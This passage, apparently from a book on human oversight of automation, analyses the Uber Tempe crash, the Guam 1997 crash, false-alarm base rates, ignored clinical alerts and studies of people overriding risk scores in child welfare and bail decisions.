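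Besides delaying emergency braking by one second, Uber had limited how quickly braking could build up. At the limit of 5 metres per second cubed, the system would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, but it registered the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Removing the delay alone would therefore have done little to help Herzberg.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly,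 but a British research centre also tested the scenario with a real car and a dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

These choices left the operator as the main protection against exactly the kind of event that the automation handled worst.

### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no such activity.

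The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. It also found that the street lighting was good enough to see her, although the scene looks much darker in the widely available dashboard camera footage.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging, so she could evidently respond to a clear alert. In the crash itself, the alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

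Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make the recording easier, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator now had more to do and had lost a colleague who might have spotted a hazard and whose presence would have made it harder to watch television.

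A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, in less than a year they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The operator in the crash had never been reprimanded, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked her recordings.

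Uber's test division also had no safety department, and its head of operations served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or developed effective measures against it.

By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car, added a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It had also changed the software to retain an object's earlier positions. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

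### Misuse and abuse in the same accident

In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the ship's officers misused their automation by relying too heavily on the map. The Tempe operator also misused hers by leaving the driving to a system she had been trained to supervise because it might fail.

Uber's conduct is harder to classify as abuse, because the company had given some thought to how its operators would perform. It taught them to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, partly to keep them alert. But it then removed the second person, disabled the backup brakes and seldom checked whether operators followed the procedure. By February 2018 it also knew that 18 operators had used their phones. Continuing to rely on one person's attention after that fits the definition of abuse well.

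On the *Royal Majesty*, responsibility for the design was more divided. One company made the receiver and another the autopilot, the installer left out the alarm, and the cruise line chose dead reckoning as the fallback. The line also relied on training at sea. The second officer's training lasted three weeks and probably gave him little practice with malfunctions. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked perfectly. Nobody seems to have been responsible for the officer's job as a whole, and he ended up with much the same job as if someone had designed it badly.

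An accident can therefore involve both misuse and abuse, and investigators who find one should still look for the other. Either an attentive operator or working emergency brakes would probably have prevented the Tempe crash. The attentional account of complacency explains why watching for rare failures is difficult, but it doesn't fully explain why the operator was streaming a television show, which she had started before she reached a public road. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency, but it might equally be described as a deliberate breach of a rule that her employer hardly enforced.

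Some privately owned cars divide the work the same way. They can steer and keep their distance, but the driver must supervise constantly. The NTSB listed inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of crashes involving such cars in Williston, Florida, in May 2016 and Culver City, California, in January 2018. After the Williston crash, it recommended that six manufacturers develop better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and to alert them when they weren't.

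Unlike Uber's operator, private drivers need no special training and have no supervisor to review a recording. The NTSB also noted that product names such as Autopilot and ProPilot can add to public confusion about what a car can do. If a manufacturer's marketing encourages drivers to expect more than the system can deliver, the manufacturer is partly responsible for the resulting misuse.

### The moral crumple zone

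In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied how people assigned responsibility after several well-known accidents with automated systems. She uses the title phrase for cases in which people wrongly blame a human who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC's summary of her work, "protects the integrity of the technological system" at the expense of the nearest operator.

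The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* connects this idea to the promise that a human in the loop can always override the automation. If people believe that promise, any failure to override looks like the human's fault. An Observer column, reproduced in Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, describes Uber's safety driver as being in this position.

The concept fits Tempe only in part. The operator had no say in the software, the brakes or the decision to have her work alone. But she could have braked or steered, had a clear view of the road, and knew that phone use was forbidden. She could probably have prevented the pedestrian's death by doing the central task of her job. Treating her only as a victim of the design would ignore this and give future operators less reason to take the task seriously.

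The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* also had real control. He could have switched to manual steering at any time, and lookouts were telling him that something was wrong. He also claimed to have seen a buoy, which deprived the master of a chance to discover the error. Elish's description fits the officers on earlier watches better. They should have compared the GPS with Loran-C, but on the open sea they had no buoys or shore lights to alert them, and the equipment's design obscured its failure.

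An operator can fairly be judged by what they knew, what they could do and what they had time to do. These criteria are close to the conditions for effective oversight that Gaube and colleagues list. An operator who met them and did nothing bears some responsibility, but this does not reduce the responsibility of an employer that made inattention likely.

Official wording can still push blame towards one party. The NTSB names a probable cause, although by regulation it does not assign fault or blame. For the *Royal Majesty*, the probable cause included the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them and faults in the equipment's design. For Tempe, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. The evidence against Uber is at least as strong as the evidence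 against the cruise line, so the probable cause alone gives too narrow a picture. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, accused both the operator and Uber of complacency, criticising Uber for deciding that it no longer needed a second person because everything was going so well.

### The failures that people caught

These two accident reports, like the ones Billings used, can't show how often people catch a failure. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had noticed many earlier losses of the GPS signal and changed the autopilot's mode until the signal returned. These successes appear in the NTSB report only because the ship later ran aground.

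Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents across Uber's test sites, and in most of them another vehicle hit the test car. In one, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, which may have prevented a worse collision. The list excludes takeovers that ended without incident.

Developers could supply some of this information. Uber asked operators to mark each takeover as critical or routine on a tablet, and California requires companies to report how often their systems disengage. But a raw count of disengagements is a poor measure of safety. According to critics cited by the NTSB, a company can lower its count by keeping the system engaged longer in risky situations, while a cautious company whose system hands over control early will look worse. A useful record would also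 include an estimate of what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened, which Uber could have produced by running the recorded data through its simulator.

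## A warning switched off: false alarms and the 1997 Guam crash

Uber held back its test car's emergency braking because it feared the car would brake hard for hazards that weren't there. The FAA, which runs US air traffic control, had a similar problem with false alarms from a warning system on Guam, and switched off almost all of the system's coverage. That coverage was still off on 6 August 1997, when a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board.

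### How Guam lost its altitude warning

A *minimum safe altitude warning* compares each aircraft's height with a map of the terrain. If an aircraft is too low, or soon will be, the system alerts a controller with a sound and a signal on the radar screen. The FAA developed it after an airliner crashed near Miami in 1972. According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), a controller had noticed that the Miami flight was at only 900 feet and asked the crew how they were doing. Because they gave a reassuring answer and he knew his equipment sometimes displayed wrong heights for a few radar sweeps, he concluded that they were in no immediate danger.

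The FAA installed the warning system at Guam in 1990 to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles. In 1993 its technicians developed software that blocked all alerts within 54 miles of the radar, and the software went into operation in February 1995. The system then covered only an outer ring one mile wide, less than 4 percent of the original area. The Guam control centre had submitted the change, and a regional office had approved it, as a temporary way to reduce nuisance alarms. When the NTSB asked for documents, the FAA could not explain the specific reasons for the change.

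FAA inspectors noted the blocked warning in July 1995 but classed it as "informational", so nobody had to follow it up. New software in April 1996 kept the same block. A second inspection report, in April 1997, didn't mention it.

The FAA also had a precedent from 1989, when a USAir jet approaching Kansas City struck transmission cables in an area where the FAA had blocked the warning to reduce false alarms. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep these blocked areas as small as possible. The FAA issued guidance, and the NTSB closed the matter in January 1994, the same month the FAA delivered the new software to Guam.

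### The missing 64 seconds

On the night of the crash, the radio beam that guides pilots down to Guam's runway was out of service. The crew had to descend in steps, checking their height and distance against a chart, and the captain descended too early. In a simulation after the accident, the original warning system alerted the approach controller 64 seconds before impact, as the aircraft passed through 1,700 feet.

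The controller would then have had to tell the airport tower, and the tower to radio the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was long enough for this. An audible alarm would have mattered because the controller had stopped watching the flight, although he was still responsible for monitoring it. He did not notice a low-altitude alert on a second radar system, which had no audible alarm, even though the alert appeared six seconds before impact and stayed on the screen for at least 23 seconds afterward.

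It is less certain that the captain would have obeyed a low-altitude alert from the tower. The aircraft had its own ground proximity warning system, and according to the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), which reproduces the NTSB's conclusions, he failed to react properly to one of its callouts and to the first officer's call to abandon the landing. He might have taken an alert from the tower more seriously, but no simulation can establish that.

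The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and his two colleagues' failure to monitor him effectively. It listed the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning, and its poor management of the system, as contributing factors. In the body of the report, the NTSB was more severe, describing the blocked system as almost completely useless and concluding that corrective action by the FAA could have prevented the crash.

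The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the accident, after adjusting its settings to produce fewer false alerts. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or one every 80 minutes, which is irritating but bearable. The speed of the fix suggests that the FAA could have made it years earlier.

### Disuse by an organisation

At Guam, an organisation decided to disuse the alarm on behalf of everyone who would work there, whereas disuse usually brings to mind one person ignoring an alarm or turning it off. A controller who has ignored ten false alarms can still respond to the eleventh, perhaps because it concerns an airliner descending towards a hill in the rain, but at Guam the software discarded the alert before it reached the controllers.

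An organisation can also keep an alarm switched off after the reasons for doing so have gone. With the alarm off, staff lose the daily experience that would show them it had improved. New staff may not even know that it is missing.

Switching a warning off is sometimes defensible. The FAA had also taken the altitude warning out of service at Aspen, Colorado, where mountains caused many false alerts, but said it had told pilots. Neither the FAA nor the NTSB's investigators could find a similar notice to pilots for Guam.

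### Why an accurate alarm is usually wrong

Even a well-made alarm can give mostly false alarms when the danger it detects is rare. Suppose a dangerous state is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99 percent of dangerous states but also sounds in 1 percent of safe ones. In a million checks, it will sound for 99 of the 100 dangerous states and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about one in 100, will be true.

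In symbols, let *p* be the share of checks in which danger is present, *h* the share of dangers that the alarm catches, and *f* the share of safe states in which it sounds. Then

share of alarms that are true = (*p* × *h*) ÷ (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If the system caught every danger, the share of alarms that are true would barely rise, to 100 in 10,099. Cutting the false alarm rate by 90% would raise it much more, to about one in 11. Parasuraman and Riley observe that people who set the balance between false alarms and misses often don't consider how rare the danger is.

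The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold at which the alarm sounds, but the alarm then misses more dangers. The table shows the results for a million checks, assuming that the alarm gives each state a danger score and that the scores for safe and dangerous states form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | False alarms | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | Alarms that are true |
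|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,999 | 99 | 1 | 1 in 102 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 94 | 6 | 1 in 12 |
| High | 100 | 82 | 18 | Nearly 1 in 2 |

Moving from the low threshold to the middle one removes about 9,000 false alarms and adds five misses, or about 1,800 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. If a miss could mean a crashed airliner, 1,800 unnecessary checks seem worth making to avoid it, assuming people respond to every alarm. If tired operators respond to only half the alarms at the low threshold, they will deal with about 50 of the 100 dangers. At the high threshold, they would deal with 82 if they responded every time. The best threshold therefore depends on how false alarms affect the people who hear them.

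Better data can reduce both kinds of error at once. The FAA had ordered a new digital terrain map for Guam, due in April 1995, but delivery slipped to August.

Working alarms in air traffic control can have very high rates of false or unnecessary alerts. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 91 percent of minimum safe altitude warnings were nuisance alerts in US centres handling aircraft between airports, and 61 percent in those handling aircraft near airports. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so some of the alerts may have been correct but unnecessary. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 alerts about possible collisions over West Africa and judged all but two to be false.

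### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

People respond to an alarm system even when it is quiet. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguished two responses, compliance and reliance. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, is taking no action while the alarm is silent. It can be called *reliance on silence* to avoid confusion. For example, a pilot with a carburettor ice warning light complies by dealing with the ice when the light comes on, and relies on silence by not checking for ice while the light is off.

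Ideally, compliance would depend on how often alarms are true, and reliance on silence would depend on how often silence means safety. In the example with one danger in 10,000 checks, the alarm stays silent 989,902 times and misses a danger only once. An operator would have good reason to doubt each alarm and still relax completely whenever the system was quiet.

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* relied on the silence of a position alarm that could not detect the fault they had. At Guam, the warning system was blocked within 54 miles and stayed silent whatever an aircraft did. A controller who didn't know about the block could easily have taken that silence as a sign that an aircraft was safe.

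### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance, and misses reduce only reliance on silence, in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a report that became a journal article in 2007. If so, designers could weigh the two effects separately. Each of the 32 students in the study used a joystick to follow a moving target while monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. In half of the 80 test trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key.

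Eight students worked without help. The others heard a voice when an automated aid detected a failure, and each group of eight had a different aid:

- The *perfect* aid made no mistakes.
- The *false-alarm-prone* aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms.
- The *miss-prone* aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

Both imperfect aids were thus right in 60 percent of trials, and the researchers told students which kind of mistake to expect.

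Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took an average of 1.91 seconds to respond to a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds for those with the miss-prone aid and 0.82 seconds for those with no aid. They were also worse than both groups at telling failures from normal readings, even though their aid caught every failure.

Misses did not reduce compliance, as students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms about as quickly as those with the perfect aid. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance on silence. Even while the alarm was silent, students with the false-alarm-prone aid followed the target less accurately than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge, although their aid never missed a failure.

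Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. Their evidence is good for the gauge but weaker for the joystick task, where the two imperfect aids did not differ by a statistically significant amount. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that pilots who received more false alerts complied less but did better on their other task, so false alarms do not always disrupt other work.

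The experiment also differed greatly from work in a control room. Failures occurred in half the trials, so 40 of the false-alarm-prone aid's 72 alarms were true, a far higher share than is usually possible when the danger is rare. The researchers measured harm to the students' performance, which doesn't account for how much more damage a miss can do than a false alarm.

### Do controllers stop listening?

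The *cry-wolf effect* is the idea that false alarms make people ignore true ones or respond to them late. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in radar records surrounding 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities. Each alert warned that two aircraft might come too close together, and 47 percent of the alerts were false.

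Controllers at facilities with higher rates of false alerts were no more likely to respond late or not at all to true ones, and aircraft there were no more likely to come too close to each other. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

This early action is probably why the false alerts did so little damage. A controller who is watching two aircraft converge doesn't need to trust the alarm, because the radar screen already shows the problem. At Guam, nobody was watching the aircraft. An alarm is most valuable in that situation, but we can learn little about it from a study of controllers who often acted before the alarm.

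Five facilities are also too few for a precise comparison, and comparing them would not reveal an effect that made controllers less responsive by the same amount at all five. Responses to alerts that are false about half the time also don't show how controllers would respond to a system like the West African one, whose alerts were almost all false.

Still, an unanswered alert is not necessarily evidence of the cry-wolf effect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, but many of those alerts were very brief. A controller may have nothing left to do if the alert disappears almost at once or if they have already turned the aircraft away from danger.

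### Ignored alerts in hospitals

Clinicians dismiss most of the warnings that hospital software gives them about risky prescriptions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug interaction alerts, depending on the healthcare system, with a median of 87 percent.

These rates do not measure what share of the overrides was justified. At an academic medical centre described in the same paper, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. Suppose clinicians there had overridden 87 percent of alerts, the median rate for drug interactions. Of every 100 alerts, 8 mattered, so at most 8 of the 87 overrides would have been mistakes and at least 79, or 91 percent, would have been justified. But the 87 overrides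 could still have included all 8 alerts that mattered. To rule this out, reviewers would have to compare individual overrides with the patients' records.

More selective alerts can have a much lower override rate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 for patients with gene variants that slow the breakdown of some drugs in this family of painkillers, which includes ibuprofen. Clinicians overrode 37 percent of the alerts. The rate was 40 percent in both the first year and the last, so there was no sign that clinicians grew tired of the alerts.

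Clinicians overrode 60 percent of these alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before, but only 4 percent when the patient had not, so they were evidently not dismissing alerts at random or purely from habit. In 845 of the 882 overrides (96 percent), the patient's previous use was a possible reason for the override. It was a good reason if the patient had tolerated a similar dose for a similar time. But a few tablets taken years ago would be little evidence that the patient could tolerate a long course at a high dose, so the 96 percent does not measure how many overrides were justified.

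*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and overlook true ones. But it cites evidence that systems of this kind have reduced medication errors among inpatients by up to 81 percent. A hospital that silenced all its alerts, as the FAA did across most of Guam's airspace, could lose that protection.

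The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it to be more selective, which cut the number of alerts by 75 percent, to about 12. Roughly four of the original 48 had mattered. If the redesign kept all four, one alert in three would now matter, compared with one in 12 before. If it lost some of them, the hospital may have reduced false alarms but increased misses.

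Some false alarms can be removed without such a trade-off, because they come from faults in the alert's design. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a patient's home medicines on admission to hospital. The reminder sometimes appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. Showing it only to the staff admitting the patient would remove those false alarms without hiding it from anyone who needs it.

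## Overriding a risk score: the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County

Nobody can judge an override without knowing whether the system was right, and a hospital's alert log doesn't record that. Researchers had an unusual chance to find out in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county gives its child-welfare hotline workers a risk score for the family in each report. For a time, a software fault made the computer display some wrong scores, and the researchers later worked out the correct ones.

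### From a phone call to an investigation

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a hotline worker decides whether to recommend an investigation, which starts with a visit to the family's home. A supervisor reviews the recommendation. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse. The worker has a choice about the rest, which mostly concern neglect.

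Workers could already look up families in a county database that covers foster care, arrests and contact with other public services. But they had little guidance on how to weigh these records, and the county couldn't tell whether workers had read them, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Workers also didn't learn what happened to a family afterwards, so they had little chance to improve.

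In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of items from the database into a score from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. The first version, which the county replaced in December 2018, also predicted whether anyone would report the child again. In that version, the worker saw the highest score across both predictions and all the children in the report.

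If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen flagged the report for "mandatory" investigation, though a worker could still close it with a supervisor's approval. Families can't correct a wrong score because they aren't allowed to know it, according to an Associated Press article published by the Pulitzer Center.

### What workers did with the wrong scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) traced the fault mainly to database queries that wrongly returned zeros. The tool then calculated a score as if, for example, part of a child's history with the agency did not exist. The researchers compared the score on the worker's screen with one recalculated from the proper inputs. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close. The data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 in which workers had a choice.

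The workers gave the tool some weight. They sent about 45 percent of reports to investigation both before and after it arrived, probably because the county had a limited number of investigators, but the mix of reports changed. Among reports whose recalculated score called for the mandatory flag, they sent 58 percent to investigation before August 2016 and 71 percent afterwards.

| What the worker saw | Sent to investigation |
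|---|---|
| A mandatory flag, correct or mistaken | 66% |
| A mandatory flag that was a mistake | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers rejected 43 percent of the mistaken flags, compared with 34 percent of all flags. They were somewhat better than chance at spotting the mistakes, but still followed more than half of them. Following a mistaken flag was not always the wrong decision, because a family just below the threshold may well need a visit.

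The workers dealt better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high. When a report deserved the flag, they were about equally likely to send it to investigation even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. But except in the highest band, they treated scores that were too high much like correct ones. This is possibly because workers who open the database can see history that a score has left out, but have nothing so obvious to find when a score is too high.

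### Catching an error, or not looking at the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people in the loop can help guard against harm from wrong scores. The results support this, but they don't show that any worker noticed an error. A worker who read the records and never looked at the score would also send high-risk families to investigation at the same rate whatever the screen displayed. The change in decisions after August 2016 suggests that the tool had some influence, but perhaps partly by prompting workers to read the records more carefully.

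Whether the worker spotted the mistake or ignored the score makes little difference to a family whose score is wrong, but it matters more to the county, which would gain little from a score that workers ignored even when it was right.

The study also defines a correct score as the one the model would have given with the proper inputs, and the model itself can be wrong about a child. Investigators' decisions are a partial check. Among the families they visited whose displayed score was between 11 and 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15 percent of the others. Because the investigators were not the hotline workers, this is good evidence that the workers had chosen well. But nobody visited the families whose reports the workers closed, so the study has no count of the children the workers missed.

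The fault was also unusually easy for people to catch, because the correct records were still in the database and the workers had learned to use them before the tool existed. They might not have caught an error in how the model weighed those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who started after August 2016 would do as well, but they don't have the data to tell. They also point out that the tool showed no reasons for its scores. A list of reasons might have exposed the missing history, or it might have led workers to think they no longer needed to open the database.

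### Workers' discretion and racial disparities

More than half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of its residents are Black. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool did not significantly change racial disparities in investigations. Later studies found that combining the tool with human judgment reduced these disparities, but they used different baselines for comparison.

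*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The tool would have sent 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children to investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool sent 50.2 percent of Black children and 43.1 percent of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

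Part of the difference could arise because the tool alone would have selected more of these children for investigation, about 59 percent compared with the workers' 47 percent. But even with a stricter cut-off, under which the county investigated only the children with a mandatory flag (about 27 percent of the total), the gap would still have been 11.7 points.

In the same data, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so the workers avoided the tool's larger disparity mostly by keeping roughly the gap they already had.

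These figures come from a second analysis, which the researchers ran after the county sent them corrected data. The disparities barely changed, but the accuracy comparison reversed. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children, and workers using it were right for 46.5 percent. In the second, the tool alone was right for 48.4 percent and workers using it for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

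Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never intended it to run without people. They compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to send a report to investigation if it involved a Black child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, roughly half. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, where the county's protocol makes investigation the default.

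Some disparity could reflect real differences in risk, but Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that before the tool, Black children were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to be investigated than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The reduction in disparity therefore looks like a real improvement. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable.

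*Better Together* (2025) reports a similar benefit from an experiment in another child-protection system. Giving workers access to a risk score reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children. Workers there saw only a score, with no default decision. Their system also had far fewer Black families than Allegheny County's, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

### When judges override a working algorithm

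The evidence from US bail hearings is much less favourable to human discretion. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial. They are legally required to release most people while limiting *misconduct*, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again. An algorithm scores both risks and recommends release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

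A fair comparison has to allow for leniency. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the researchers compared the misconduct rate among those 80 with the rate among the 80 whom the algorithm scored as safest. The judge may have detained some of the algorithm's 80, and nobody can observe what those detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, and some judges released almost everyone with a low score. The researchers used those judges' cases to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

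By this measure, an estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although the margin of error on that figure is wide.

The researchers also estimate that releasing every defendant would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent, below the actual 15.9 percent among those the judges released. Total misconduct would still have been higher, at about 15 cases per 100 defendants instead of about 13, because the judges released only 83 percent of defendants.

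Other aims, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups more equally, do not seem to explain the judges' results. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society, and the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

The findings from Pittsburgh and the bail court are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. The hotline's score was wrong because inputs were missing, and the workers could see the missing information. The bail algorithm worked as designed. Its errors were mostly unavoidable, since nobody can predict exactly who will miss a court date, and a judge can improve on it only by using relevant information that it lacks. The two studies also measured success differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compared workers' decisions with the corrected score,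 a standard that could not show whether workers did better than the model. Angelova and colleagues used what defendants actually did.

### What the better judges used

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a weaker group, who very probably did worse than the algorithm, and a stronger group of everyone else. The weaker group raised misconduct by an average of 3.5 points, while the stronger group lowered it by 1.5.

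The stronger judges did not override the algorithm less often than the weaker ones, and the two groups had similar amounts of experience. Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs, such as age and prior arrests, in almost the same way. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, and no other background characteristic clearly mattered.

The difference seems to come from information that the algorithm didn't use. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to warnings that did predict it, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant might threaten someone. They also set cash bail more often, although the report didn't include any information about what a defendant could afford. Stronger judges more often required treatment for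 drug or alcohol problems, or supervision before trial.

Weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant news. After they heard a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate did not noticeably change, although the difference between the groups falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

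Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey, in which the stronger ones reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race. This fits the court records, but the sample is small and the judges were describing their own decisions.

Misconduct was 3.5 points higher under the weaker judges than under the stronger ones. Information recorded in the risk reports, including what the algorithm didn't use, accounts for only about 1.0 of those points. The rest may come from inconsistency or from details that nobody recorded, so a court can't match the stronger judges just by giving everyone a checklist. Angelova and colleagues suggest helping judges learn by telling them how the people they released went on to behave.

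Public pressure is a poor substitute for that feedback. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed. A recommendation may also make some decisions easier to defend. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, and the results suggest that it did so by changing the consequences of such decisions for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may expect more blame if that person reoffends.

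### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People sometimes reject advice from a system that is better than they are. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called one form of this *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In one of their tasks, people used applications to forecast how well students would do on an MBA course. Those who had watched a statistical model make such forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than a person. This resembles the loss of trust after errors described above, but here it is compared with how people treat a human forecaster who also makes mistakes.

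Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. People gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

Both can be true, because in the typical appreciation experiment people hadn't seen the algorithm fail. The students in Dzindolet's soldier studies likewise trusted their aid until they saw it make errors.

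The task may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most studies of algorithm aversion ask people to predict the future, which always involves some error, while studies of automation bias tend to ask them to diagnose a present fault. But experts can also underuse AI in diagnosis. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

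### Letting people adjust the forecast

In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people were less averse to using an imperfect forecast if they could adjust it, even slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise the finding as people knowingly giving up some accuracy to gain some control.

This gives designers a reason to keep a person in the loop that doesn't depend on the person catching errors. In an invented example, a model's forecasts of students' exam scores are wrong by an average of 10 points, and teachers' forecasts by 16. If teachers can't change the model's forecast, 40 percent of them use it, and the average error across all teachers is 13.6 points. If they can change it by a few points, 80 percent use it. Their changes raise its average error to 11 points, but the average across all teachers still falls to 12 because more of them use the model.

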